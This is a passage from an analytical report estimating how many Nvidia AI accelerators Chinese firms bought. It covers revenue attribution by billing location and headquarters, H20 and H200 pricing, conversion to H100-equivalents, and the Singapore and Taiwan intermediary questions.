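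Other accelerators sold into China could explain part of the remainder, but Nvidia's own account gives this explanation little support. Export rules closed the ordinary route for its better chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced accelerators had gone from 95% to zero (Tom's Hardware, 2025). Huang was a critic of the controls and had reason to stress the loss, but the near absence of licensed H20 sales is consistent with his statement. The remainder could still include weaker data-centre cards such as the L40, which Epoch AI leaves out of its count because there is little information about their sales.

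Nvidia's reported China revenue may include accelerators for use outside China, bought by Chinese server makers that sell abroad or by Chinese companies that equip foreign data centres. The filings don't rule out either explanation, and Nvidia doesn't publish enough to measure how much either adds.

The next table divides the $19.7 billion under low and high assumptions about ordinary sales. In the high case, the $11.21 billion also covers software and any networking that Chinese customers bought separately from H20s, because the October ceiling applies to all of them together.

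| Part of fiscal 2026 China revenue, $ billion | Ordinary sales low | Ordinary sales high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H20s sold to China | 4.66 | 4.66 |
| Gaming, workstation, car and other ordinary sales | 5.55 | 11.21 |
| Networking sold with the H20s | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Unexplained | 8.57 | 2.91 |
| Total | 19.68 | 19.68 |

This leaves roughly $3 billion to $9 billion unexplained. The true figure could fall outside that range, since Chinese customers' share of gaming revenue could have changed during the year. The most likely explanation is that Chinese-headquartered companies bought data-centre equipment for use or resale elsewhere. An estimate of chips in mainland China can leave this money out, but an estimate of everything Chinese firms own has to include it, because some of it may have paid for their foreign clusters.

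The unexplained revenue has since grown. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia's reported China revenue, excluding licensed H200s, was at least $6.99 billion, while its worldwide revenue outside data centres was $7.20 billion. Even if Chinese customers bought half of those non-data-centre products, $3.4 billion or more would be unexplained.

### Checking the quarters by billing location

Nvidia was still publishing regional revenue by billing location when H20 sales stopped, so an analyst can compare the quarters before and after. *Random Memories from When Nvidia and Singapore Were in a Relationship*, a collection of posts by the pseudonymous commentator kakashiii111, gives $5.5 billion for China in the quarter to April 2025. Gordon gives $2.8 billion for the following quarter.

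| $ billion | Quarter to April 2025 | Quarter to July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China revenue by billing location | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| H20 sales to China | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| Billing figure minus all H20s | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| China revenue by headquarters | 9.7 | 4.0 |
| Headquarters figure minus billing figure | 4.2 | 1.2 |

A close estimate from the company-wide method in one quarter doesn't show that the method will work in the next. Data-centre products were 89% of Nvidia's revenue in the April quarter, which implies $4.9 billion of data-centre sales to China, close to the $4.6 billion of H20 sales. The same calculation gives $2.5 billion for the July quarter, although Chinese customers received no H20s in that period.

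The third row is odd because, if Nvidia billed every H20 to an address in China, its other sales billed there tripled in three months, from $0.9 billion to $2.8 billion, while its worldwide revenue outside data centres grew by only 14%. It seems more likely that Nvidia billed some of the H20s elsewhere. If its other sales billed in China were already $2.8 billion in April, the H20s billed elsewhere were worth about $1.9 billion.

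kakashiii111 reached a similar conclusion from Singapore's figures. Revenue billed to Singapore rose by about $3 billion in the April quarter, twice its usual increase, and the commentator guessed that at least $1 billion of this was H20s for Chinese companies. The guess relies heavily on a short trend, and one of Nvidia's disclosures counts against it. Nvidia attributed 99% of its "controlled data center compute revenue" billed to Singapore to US-based customers in the July quarter, and kakashiii111 mentions a similar claim for the April quarter. If that category included H20s, the remaining 1% would leave room for less than $0.1 billion of them. Nvidia could have billed them in a third country, or the category could have excluded the H20, which needed no licence for most of the quarter.

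Subtracting H20 sales from revenue billed to China is unreliable because that revenue may not include all of those sales. This problem doesn't affect the fiscal 2026 calculation based on customers' headquarters, as long as the buyers' parent companies were Chinese.

### How Epoch AI attributes Nvidia's sales to China

Epoch AI mostly attributes China-specific chips to Chinese customers instead of starting from vendors' reported China revenue. For periods when that isn't possible, it uses disclosed shares. An H20 bought through a Singapore office therefore still counts as a Chinese purchase. The count never includes gaming cards or networking equipment. Epoch estimates smuggled chips separately.

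In practice, the rule uses different evidence for each generation of chips:

| Chip | Main period of sale to China | Basis of Epoch AI's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 2020 to 2022 | An assumed 10% to 20% of the A100s sold before export controls |
| A800 and H800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | China's share of data-centre sales, 19% |
| H20 | February 2024 to April 2025 | China's share of Nvidia's revenue, about 13%, and the $4.6 billion of sales that Nvidia stated |

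The A100 estimate is the least certain. ChinaTalk, which uses Epoch's data, puts Chinese purchases at about 198,000 A100s. If that corresponds to a 15% share, a 10% share would be 132,000 and a 20% share would be 264,000.

The A800 and H800 model names add less information than they seem to, because Epoch infers the number of these chips from Chinese purchases in the period and then assigns the chips to China. If the 19% share is wrong, the chip count is wrong by the same proportion. It also isn't clear that Nvidia sold the two chips only in China, but this matters little because the estimate began with Chinese purchases.

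The H20 estimate also relies on regional revenue for most of the chip's life. China's 13% share of total revenue matches Nvidia's billing figures for fiscal 2025. Multiplying that share by worldwide compute revenue, as in the company-wide method, gives about $13.3 billion of H20s for that year. At the middle of Epoch AI's price ranges, that revenue and the later $4.6 billion come to 1.49 million chips. ChinaTalk's figure from Epoch's data is 1,495,000, so its calculation was probably similar.

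Classifying revenue by customers' headquarters instead of billing location would raise China's share for fiscal 2025 from 13% to 19% and the implied H20 revenue to $19.6 billion. Switching would be a mistake without further evidence, because the extra revenue may not have come from H20s. In February 2025, Reuters cited analysts who estimated 2024 H20 revenue at over $12 billion, which is much closer to the billing-based figure. The billing method may be accurate partly because its errors offset each other, since it excludes H20s invoiced abroad but counts some gaming and networking revenue as accelerator revenue.

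Epoch AI was right to prefer stated H20 sales where they existed, but that is harder to do for the H200. Nvidia sells the H200 worldwide, so an H200 sale doesn't imply a Chinese buyer. For the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia gave only an upper limit on its H200 sales to China. The next quarter's $2.4 billion is a firmer starting point, and an analyst can convert it into a number of chips without using Nvidia's reported China revenue.

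## Turning revenue into chip counts and computing power

With a figure for accelerator revenue in hand, an analyst needs one division to get chips and one multiplication to get computing power:

> Chips = accelerator revenue ÷ average selling price
>
> H100-equivalents = chips × relative speed

Accelerator revenue excludes networking and gaming cards. The average selling price is the vendor's revenue per chip. Relative speed is the chip's peak arithmetic speed divided by the H100's. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) measures that speed in dense 8-bit operations per second. 8-bit numbers are short and imprecise, but AI models can often use them. "Dense" means that the figure excludes the extra speed chips gain by skipping zeros.

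SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* puts the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. US export rules calculate a chip's "total processing performance" by multiplying its speed by the number of bits in each operation. The H20's total is 2,368, and dividing by eight gives 296 trillion operations per second, or 0.15 of an H100. The A100 performs 624 trillion, or about 0.32 of an H100. The H800 and H200 count as one H100 each.

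The quarter to April 2025 is the easiest to convert because Nvidia reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales. Epoch AI uses a price range of $10,000 to $13,000 per chip for that year.

| Assumed H20 price | Chips | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10,000 | 460,000 | 69,000 |
| $11,400 | 404,000 | 60,500 |
| $13,000 | 354,000 | 53,100 |

The middle price is the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the low and high prices. It is 14% above the low price, and the high price is 14% above it. Rounding in the $4.6 billion figure could change the count by only about 4,400 chips in either direction, so nearly all the uncertainty in the count comes from the price.

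Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s to China in the quarter to October 2026. Dividing that by Epoch AI's 2025 price range for the H100 and H200, $22,000 to $30,000, gives 80,000 to 109,000 chips if prices have not changed much since. Reuters put the number of H200s waiting in Hong Kong that November at about 600,000, which would be worth $13.2 billion even at $22,000 each. Either Nvidia had not booked most of them as sales by the end of October, or the count is too high.

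### The evidence on prices

Nvidia does not publish prices for its China-specific chips, so analysts rely on press reports. The table uses the geometric mean wherever there is a range.

| Chip | Price per chip | Relative speed | Price per H100-equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A800, 2023 | about $10,000 | 0.32 | about $32,000 |
| H800, 2023 | $25,000 to $35,000 | 1.00 | about $30,000 |
| H20, 2024 | $10,000 to $15,000 | 0.15 | about $82,000 |
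| H20, 2025 | $10,000 to $13,000 | 0.15 | about $76,000 |

The A800 price comes from a single Financial Times report, and Epoch AI thinks it probably covered only the chip. For the near-identical A100, Epoch AI assumes a price between $10,000 and $15,000, partly because Nvidia also sold some A100s inside servers.

Evidence for the H20's price is better. Reuters reported $12,000 to $15,000 per card in February 2024, and the hardware site TechPowerUp reported $12,000 that July. The analysts Reuters cited in February 2025 estimated 2024 H20 shipments at about a million and revenue at over $12 billion, which again implies about $12,000 per card. This last figure may not be independent evidence, since the analysts could have calculated revenue by multiplying a chip count by a price reported in the press.

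The lower ceiling for 2025 is harder to justify because Epoch AI gives no new price report for that year. Keeping the 2024 ceiling of $15,000 would reduce the lowest count for the April quarter from 354,000 chips to 307,000.

### Street prices, server prices and revenue per chip

A report that a chip "costs" $35,000 could mean the vendor's revenue per chip, the street price, or the server price. The street price is what a reseller charges the final buyer, including the reseller's margin and any markup due to scarcity. The server price includes the rest of the machine. When the formula starts from the vendor's revenue, the correct price to use is the vendor's revenue per chip.

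One article that Epoch AI cites gave street prices for the H800 from $35,000 to $69,000, though Epoch considers the upper end almost certainly unrepresentative. Dividing Nvidia's revenue by $69,000 instead of $29,600, the middle of Epoch's own range, would make the chip count 57% lower.

Reuters reported that a server with eight H800s sold for 2 million yuan, about $280,000, or $35,000 per accelerator. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that the eight accelerators in an equivalent H100 server cost $195,000 and the whole server about 38% more. If the other components added the same percentage to the price of the H800 server, each chip cost about $25,400. Epoch's range of $25,000 to $35,000 per chip therefore roughly matches the Reuters price excluding the rest of the server at the low end and including it at the high end.

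Nvidia's revenue per chip should be much closer to the lower reading, because other companies build most of the servers. A 2023 article estimated that servers packaged by Nvidia brought in about 20% of its data-centre revenue. If each server cost 38% more than its accelerators alone, the other parts made up about 5.5% of data-centre revenue and raised Nvidia's revenue per chip by about 6%. The effect on compute revenue is probably smaller, since Nvidia reports the networking parts separately.

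The server price is the right one when the analyst starts from a buyer's spending. A Chinese firm that spent $280 million on H800 servers at Reuters' price got 1,000 servers and 8,000 chips. Dividing its spending by $25,000 per chip would give 11,200 chips.

Applying an average price to one large customer causes a smaller error, because large customers may get discounts. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that the largest American cloud companies pay 5% to 10% less for servers than smaller cloud companies. Since the largest companies account for about half the market, they get 3% to 6% more chips per dollar than the average price implies. If Alibaba or ByteDance negotiated similar discounts, an estimate of its purchases would be slightly low. A total for all Chinese buyers of a China-specific chip would not have this problem, as long as the average price reflected the discounts.

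### When one revenue figure covers several chips

In 2023 Chinese customers were buying both A800s and H800s, and Nvidia did not break down its sales between the two. If customers spent $1 billion, half on A800s at $10,000 each and half on H800s at $29,600 each, they would have received 50,000 A800s and 16,900 H800s. That is 66,900 chips at an average selling price of about $14,900. An analyst who divided the $1 billion by the simple average of the two prices, $19,800, would get 50,500 chips, about a quarter too few. The simple average is too high because it weights the two prices equally, when customers received about three times as many of the cheaper A800s.

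The split between A800s and H800s affects computing power far less than it affects the chip count. The $1 billion would have bought either 100,000 A800s, equal to about 31,500 H100-equivalents, or 33,800 H800s, equal to 33,800 H100-equivalents. The chip count differs by a factor of three but the computing power by only 7%, because Nvidia charged about the same per unit of arithmetic speed for both chips. An estimate for 2023 is therefore better expressed in H100-equivalents than in chips.

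This doesn't apply to the H20, which cost more than twice as much per H100-equivalent as the H800. If an analyst mistakenly treats $1 billion of H20 sales as H800 sales, the estimated chip count falls from about 82,000 to 33,800, but the estimated computing power rises from 12,300 to 33,800 H100-equivalents.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

For most quarters the price is not the only unknown. Nvidia did not state H20 revenue for fiscal 2025, so an estimate for that year has to allow for errors in revenue too. Epoch AI handles this with Monte Carlo simulation, which replaces each uncertain input with a range and repeats the calculation many times with random values:

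1. Draw a value for each input, such as the share of compute revenue that came from hardware, the share that came from each chip model, and each model's price.
2. Calculate the number of chips from those values.
3. Repeat thousands of times and sort the results.
4. Report the middle result as the median, and the range that contains the central 90% of results.

For the April 2025 quarter, an H20 price of $10,700 in one draw would give 430,000 chips, while a price of $12,300 in the next would give 374,000.

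Drawing revenue and price at random from their ranges usually gives a narrower range of chip counts than combining the extremes. Suppose the central estimate is 400,000 chips, revenue could be 15% too high or too low, and the price could be off by 14%. Combining the worst cases gives a range of about 305,000 to 524,000 chips. If the two errors are independent, they will seldom both be at their worst and push the count in the same direction, so random draws would give a range of roughly 330,000 to 484,000.

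Drawing a new price for each quarter narrows the error in the annual total, but this is only legitimate when the quarterly errors are independent. Suppose the estimate is 100,000 chips a quarter, with a possible price error of 14% in each. With separate draws, the errors partly cancel, and the annual total of 400,000 appears accurate to within about 28,000. But if all four prices come from the same Reuters report, they share the same error, and the total could be off by 56,000. Epoch AI handled a similar problem in its model of smuggled chips by adding a random shock shared by every part of 2025. H20 prices should also share an error across quarters, since a few press reports cover the whole period.

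Random draws also cannot correct an input range that is set too high or too low. In January 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, Amazon's own AI chip, based largely on evidence from data centres. A month later, Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million.

### Testing the model against Nvidia's totals

Nvidia's revenue allows a better test, because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has disclosed some actual chip counts. By October 2025, Huang said, Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation outside China, meaning H100s and H200s. It had also shipped 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell. (Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwells, but it counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.)

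| Chips shipped outside China by October 2025 | Nvidia | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 4.0 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 3.0 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| Both | 7.0 million | 6.84 million | −2% |

The close match in the bottom row comes in large part from errors that cancel. The Hopper result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI had raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's disclosure. Blackwell is the fairer test, and the model's estimate for it was off by 15%. Rounding can't explain that gap, since 2.5 million chips would have appeared on the slide as 5 million.

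One possible cause is that Epoch's Blackwell prices are too high, by about 18% if everything else in the model is right. Nvidia may also have sold more of the cheaper Blackwell models than Epoch assumed, or Epoch may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper.

The gap in Hopper revenue is larger. Huang put it at $100 billion outside China, or $25,000 a chip, whereas Epoch AI's allocation of Nvidia's compute revenue implies about $126 billion. Huang may have rounded heavily. Epoch also suggests that its figure includes revenue from server parts, software and the L40, a weaker data-centre card, though it doubts that L40 sales were close to $20 billion.

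For China, the test is indirect because both totals leave out Chinese sales. It shows that dividing Nvidia's revenue by press-reported prices can get within about 15% of the actual count for a whole generation of chips, when the revenue split is roughly right. Epoch's evidence doesn't support a much narrower margin for an H20 count. If the model undercounted H20s by the same proportion as Blackwells, the true figure for the April 2025 quarter would be about 477,000. Since Nvidia stated its H20 revenue for that quarter, the average price would have to be about $9,650, just below the bottom of Epoch's range.

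The $26 billion gap might also include some Chinese purchases. Using China's share of revenue by customers' headquarters would move about $6.3 billion of fiscal 2025 revenue from other chips to the H20, which could account for up to a quarter of the gap. Epoch doesn't list this explanation, and the others are at least as plausible. Still, the test can't rule out that Epoch's H20 revenue for that year is too low.

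### Official sales since 2022

Chinese customers imported almost $18 billion of H20s, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the licence requirement of April 2025, according to Epoch AI. The earlier count of 1.49 million chips gives a similar total of 224,000, at 0.15 H100-equivalents per chip. The lowest prices in the 2024 and 2025 ranges would give 1.79 million chips, or 269,000 H100-equivalents, and the highest would give 1.24 million chips, or 186,000.

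Epoch AI's median estimate of the total Nvidia computing power sold officially to Chinese customers since 2022 is 400,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 2% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch estimates the main chip designers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

The parts fit the total reasonably well. By ChinaTalk's counts, which use Epoch's data, the H20s contribute 224,000 H100-equivalents, the H800s 116,000, and the 198,000 A100s 62,000, for a total of 402,000. Any A800s not counted among the A100s would raise the sum. The H20 accounts for more than 80% of these chips and a little over half of their computing power, so the Chinese total depends heavily on whether 0.15 H100-equivalents is a fair value for an H20.

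### What H100-equivalents leave out

An H20 is much better for running models than its arithmetic speed suggests. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. Memory bandwidth is how fast the chip can do this, and if it is too low, the arithmetic units sit idle. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the American think tank IFP, calls processing power the main determinant of training performance and treats memory bandwidth as the requirement for running models. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) adds that bandwidth matters especially for long inputs and outputs.

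When details of the H20 emerged, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) wrote that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. That description fits the H20, which has fast memory. By that measure, an H20 is worth 1.2 H100s instead of 0.15, or eight times as much.

Neither figure holds for every use. A chip can read the parameters once and use them to generate a token for each of many users. More users means more arithmetic but no more reading, so the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit much sooner than the H100. The table shows this for a hypothetical model with 40 billion 8-bit parameters, assuming two operations per parameter for each token and H20 memory that is 20% faster than the H100's 3.35 trillion bytes per second.

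| Users served at once | H100, tokens per second for each user | H20, tokens per second for each user | H20 relative to H100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 84 | 101 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 84 | 37 | 0.44 |
| 300 | 82 | 12 | 0.15 |

With one user, memory speed is the main limit on both chips. At 100 users, arithmetic speed limits the H20 but not the H100, and by 300 it limits both. The calculation leaves out the record of each conversation, which the chip must also read. Reading this record favours the H20, and the record grows with the length of the text. The calculation also leaves out the first stage of answering, when the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once and arithmetic speed matters most.

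Prices offer some support for a value above 0.15. In 2024 Chinese customers paid about $82,000 per H100-equivalent for H20s, while other customers paid about $28,000 for an H100. The Chinese customers would have had little reason to pay so much for arithmetic alone, although export controls had left them without a better Nvidia chip to buy.

H100-equivalents are also inaccurate for other chips. The H800 counts as a full H100 even though Nvidia slowed its links to other chips, and training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. The H200 also counts as one H100. It has the same processor, as IFP notes, but more and newer memory makes it better at running models. Blablová and Rahman cite SemiAnalysis tests in which even the H100 achieved only 70% to 75% of its theoretical 16-bit speed.

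Epoch has begun to use a separate measure of chips' ability to run models. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Those are global figures for a changing mix of chips, so their ratio can't be used as a correction for the H20.

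An analyst can avoid much of the problem by publishing the number of chips of each model next to the total in H100-equivalents. Readers can then keep the H20's weight of 0.15 for training or substitute a higher one for running models. At the 0.44 from the example with 100 users, China's 1.49 million H20s would count as about 660,000 H100s, well above Epoch's 400,000 for all official Nvidia sales since 2022.

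## Correcting for server makers, distributors and invoicing centres

An analyst who divides Nvidia's China revenue by a chip price assumes that the company paying Nvidia will own the chips, but often it won't. The analyst has to add Chinese purchases that Nvidia books under other countries and subtract foreign purchases that it books under China. Most of the companies between Nvidia and the final owner are lawful businesses, and they would distort the China figure even if there were no smuggling.

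The size of the distortion depends on whether the intermediary belongs to the buyer. If a Chinese firm pays through its own Singapore office, classifying revenue by customer headquarters instead of billing location counts the sale under China. If it buys from a Taiwanese server maker that pays the chip vendor from Taipei, neither method counts the sale under China, because server makers and distributors are separate companies with their own headquarters.

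### The dispute over Singapore

Customers billed in Singapore provided 18% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2025, but chips delivered there accounted for less than 2%, according to a Financial Times report quoted on Slashdot.

The argument about this gap began in late 2023, when Nvidia reported $2.7 billion of quarterly revenue from Singapore, five times as much as a year earlier. The trade publication DatacenterDynamics wrote that Nvidia was shipping a surprising amount there, mistaking where customers were billed for where the chips went. One online commentator thought the chips were for Singapore's own data centres, another pointed out that the figure showed only where customers were billed, and a third suspected that Chinese companies had set up shell companies to get around US restrictions.

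Singapore's data centres could not have housed that many chips. $2.7 billion would buy 108,000 H100s at about $25,000 each. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so together they would need about 76 megawatts, not counting cooling. Singapore had recently allowed four companies to build a combined 80 megawatts of new data-centre capacity, and a single quarter's purchases would have used nearly all of it.

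The suspicion about Chinese buyers lasted longer. kakashiii111 called Singapore a "global rerouting hotspot" and stressed that companies began billing heavily through it in late 2022, just after the first US restrictions. Gao and Heijmans (2025) reported in *Singapore buys only small amount of Nvidia chips, official says* that after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong AI model in early 2025, US officials looked into whether it had bought restricted Nvidia chips through third parties in Singapore. American lawmakers singled out Singapore in a letter calling for strict licensing requirements for countries that would not curb shipments to China (TrendForce, *Singapore States Less Than 1% of NVIDIA’s Revenue Tied to Physical Shipments*, 2025).

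Nvidia replied that its filings listed "bill to" rather than "ship to" locations. It said many customers used their Singapore entities "for products destined for the U.S. and the west" (*NVIDIA clarifies Singapore revenue not indicative of China diversion*, 2025). The Singaporean minister Tan See Leng told lawmakers that the few products delivered to Singapore went mostly to major enterprises and the government. Tan called centralised billing common practice and said this was what officials had found "so far from our checks".

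The delivery figures are good evidence that chips don't pass through Singapore on a huge scale, but they don't show where the other chips went. Even 2% of Nvidia's fiscal 2025 revenue is $2.6 billion, enough for about 100,000 H100s at $25,700 each, the middle of Epoch AI's 2025 price range.

The Financial Times reported in November 2026 that Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary had booked $117.8 billion of revenue in the year to January 2026, including $13.6 billion from another Nvidia company. The remaining $104 billion is easy to misread because it counts sales made by the subsidiary, wherever customers were billed, while Nvidia's old Singapore line counted sales to customers billed in Singapore. The subsidiary's outside revenue had grown by 72%, so it was about $61 billion a year earlier, when revenue from customers billed in Singapore was only $23.7 billion.

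### Testing both readings against the recast

When Nvidia restated its fiscal 2025 revenue by customers' headquarters, it had to reassign that $23.7 billion. China's revenue rose by $7.9 billion and that of the United States by $16.2 billion. The larger US gain suggests that Singapore was not mainly a front for Chinese buyers. But Nvidia's remark about products for the US and the west was incomplete, because Chinese customers evidently made up a large minority of those billed abroad.

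The recast figures are a poor test of diversion. If a Chinese firm bought H20s through its Singapore office while the H20 needed no licence, the sale would count under China even though it was an ordinary official purchase. Sales to a smuggler's front company with its head office in Singapore or Malaysia would count under "Other". That category came to $4.4 billion in fiscal 2025, which limits how much Nvidia could have sold directly to such companies, but these companies could also have bought from server makers.

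The figures don't establish that Chinese firms accounted for $7.9 billion of the $23.7 billion billed to Singapore, because each shift is a net figure. Both invented patterns below reproduce Nvidia's two published tables for fiscal 2025.

| Where Nvidia sent the bill → customer's headquarters, $ billion | Few Chinese buyers in Singapore | Many Chinese buyers in Singapore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore → China | 2.00 | 12.00 |
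| Singapore → United States | 16.22 | 11.68 |
| Singapore → Taiwan | 3.03 | 0.00 |
| Singapore → Singapore or other countries | 2.43 | 0.00 |
| Other countries → China | 5.94 | 0.00 |
| Other countries → United States | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| Other countries → Taiwan | 0.00 | 3.03 |
| China → United States | 0.00 | 4.06 |
| Net gain for China | 7.94 | 7.94 |
| Net gain for the United States | 16.22 | 16.22 |

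In the left-hand pattern, most Chinese customers billed abroad are billed in places such as Japan or Germany. In the right-hand pattern, American companies are billed $4.06 billion at their offices in China. Reassigning that amount to the United States offsets, and so hides, part of the revenue China gains from Singapore.

The net shifts alone allow an even wider range for Singapore's contribution to China's $7.94 billion gain. Nvidia billed $7.88 billion to customers in "Other" in fiscal 2025. If all of those customers were Chinese, and Nvidia billed no Chinese customers in Taiwan or the United States, Singapore could have contributed as little as $0.06 billion. The maximum is $7.94 billion only if Nvidia billed no foreign customers in China.

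The quarter to April 2025 gives a tighter minimum. A year later, Nvidia published recast figures for it.

| Quarter to April 2025, $ billion | By billing location | By headquarters | Shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 20.74 | 25.69 | +4.95 |
| Singapore | 9.02 | no separate line | −9.02 |
| Taiwan | 7.16 | 7.65 | +0.49 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 5.52 | 9.66 | +4.14 |
| Other | 1.63 | 1.07 | −0.56 |

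This time "Other" was too small to account for China's gain. Even if all $1.63 billion of it came from Chinese customers, at least $2.5 billion more must have come from Chinese customers billed in Singapore, Taiwan or the United States. Singapore is the most likely of the three. If the whole $2.5 billion was billed there, Chinese companies placed more than 25% of Singapore-billed orders that quarter, by value.

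### What the 99% statement covers

That result seems to contradict the best-known claim in the dispute, Nvidia's statement in its original report for the April quarter that orders from US-based customers accounted for "over 99% of controlled Data Center compute revenue billed to Singapore". Wccftech, a hardware news site, quotes the same claim for the July quarter and concludes that it rules out AI chips going from Singapore to China.

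Nvidia's claim is much narrower than that. "Controlled" refers to products that meet either of two US export classifications, and Nvidia's examples include the A100, A800, H100, H800 and H200 but not the H20. Chinese firms could buy the H20 without a licence until 9 April 2025, so it was almost certainly outside the category. The claim also excludes networking equipment, which isn't "compute", and gaming cards, which aren't data-centre products. Nvidia didn't say how much of Singapore's $9.0 billion was in the controlled category.

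The statement is also about who placed the orders. Nvidia's direct customers include server makers and distributors, so a US-based customer could be a server maker that sells to buyers anywhere. Nvidia didn't define "based". The statement covers only the first half of fiscal 2026, so it doesn't show who accounted for the previous year's $23.7 billion.

kakashiii111 made the opposite mistake and applied the 99% to all of Singapore's revenue. On that reading, American customers should have provided 68% of Nvidia's revenue in the April quarter, and kakashiii111 saw a contradiction with the 53% in the filing. But the 53% was the share from *outside* the United States. The recast later put the American share at 58%, well short of 68%, which fits a Singapore line that included a lot of Chinese money.

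So the 99% statement can be true even though Chinese companies bought billions of dollars of goods through Singapore, as long as those goods were mostly H20s, networking equipment and other uncontrolled products. The July quarter supports this, because the gap between the China figures by headquarters and by billing location shrank from $4.1 billion to about $1.2 billion once H20 sales to China had stopped.

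The $2.9 billion drop also gives a high estimate of the value of H20s that Nvidia billed outside China in the April quarter, compared with the earlier estimate of $1.9 billion. The higher figure assumes that the fall in Chinese customers' other purchases between the two quarters was entirely in goods billed in China. Both figures assume that foreign companies billed in China bought about the same amount in each quarter. At $11,400 each, $1.9 billion to $2.9 billion would be 167,000 to 254,000 H20s, out of roughly 404,000 sold that quarter. kakashiii111's guess that at least $1 billion of H20s went through Singapore now looks cautious, although these were lawful purchases and not evidence of smuggling.

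An analyst who uses the headquarters figures doesn't need to make these corrections. One who has only billing figures, as for fiscal 2023, should assume they probably miss purchases by Chinese firms' foreign offices. Adding a fixed fraction of Singapore's revenue isn't a good correction, because China's gain under the headquarters figures was 34% of Singapore's revenue in fiscal 2025, 46% in the April quarter and only about 12% in the July quarter.

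### Taiwanese server makers

Taiwan is harder to correct for because classifying revenue by customers' headquarters barely changes its figure. Many of the server makers that buy Nvidia's chips are headquartered there, and neither basis shows who buys their servers. However, in a footnote to its regional table for fiscal 2026, Nvidia estimated that 76% of data-centre revenue from Taiwan-headquartered customers was for end customers based in the United States and Europe.

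That leaves 24% for the rest of the world. Taiwan's revenue was $42.3 billion, and 24% of that is $10.2 billion, the most that could have come from data-centre products for end customers there. The real sum was probably smaller, because the 76% refers only to data-centre revenue and Taiwanese companies also buy gaming chips. If data-centre products made up 90% of Taiwan's purchases, as they did of Nvidia's total revenue, the figure falls to $9.1 billion. Subtracting networking at its company-wide share leaves about $7.6 billion for accelerators and other compute products.

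The 76% is itself an estimate. Nvidia says in a later report that it estimates revenue from indirect customers using purchase orders, product specifications, internal sales data and other sources. It knows which server maker ordered a chip but has to infer whose data centre the server is for.

Chinese firms may account for little of the $10.2 billion. That figure has to cover every buyer outside the United States and Europe, including buyers in Taiwan itself, Japan, South Korea, India, the Gulf states and South-East Asia. Export rules also apply to chips inside finished servers, so a Chinese firm could not avoid the licence requirement by buying from a Taiwanese company. After April 2025, Nvidia earned only about $60 million from licensed H20s and nothing from licensed H200s in the rest of fiscal 2026.

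Some H20s may well have reached Chinese firms in Taiwanese servers before the licence requirement, which is another reason to start from Nvidia's stated H20 revenue where it exists. The $4.6 billion for the April quarter includes H20s sold through server makers, so adding a separate correction for Taiwan would count them twice. But if some of that revenue is recorded under Taiwan, subtracting the full $4.6 billion from China's revenue understates the unexplained part of the China figure.

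A small positive correction is reasonable for other lawful purchases. If a tenth of the $10.2 billion was for Chinese buyers, the correction would be $1.0 billion, or 5% of that year's China revenue. The one-tenth is a guess, meant only to illustrate the scale.

Nvidia didn't repeat the footnote in its next two quarterly reports, while its Taiwan revenue rose from $12.0 billion in the April 2026 quarter to $27.0 billion in the July quarter and $30.3 billion in the October quarter (Second Order by TKN, 2026, *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan*). Applying the old 24% to all three quarters gives a ceiling of $16.6 billion, but that percentage may no longer hold. In the July quarter, Nvidia's American revenue fell by 6% while its Taiwan revenue more than doubled. This could have happened just because American cloud companies started buying more of their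 chips inside Taiwanese servers, which would have raised the American share of Taiwan revenue.

The October figure is also less settled than usual. Nvidia notified the Securities and Exchange Commission on 4 December 2026 that it could not file its quarterly report on time because of weaknesses in its financial controls (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA Delays 10-Q Filing After Disclosing Material Control Weaknesses*, 2026). According to Second Order by TKN, Nvidia also said in the notice that it is re-evaluating certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan and any effects on its accounts, but that the weaknesses did not cause misstatements in past financial statements. The commission had already opened an inquiry into Nvidia's accounting. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* says it is unclear whether the inquiry is related to the change from billing location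 to headquarters location.

### Chinese server makers that sell abroad

Chinese server makers such as Lenovo and Inspur cause the opposite error, because reporting by headquarters counts their purchases as Chinese even when they sell the servers abroad. The switch to this method increased the error where these companies had been billed abroad. Lenovo is also hard to classify because its registered office is in Hong Kong and it has head offices in Beijing and North Carolina. Nvidia doesn't disclose which country it assigns Lenovo to.

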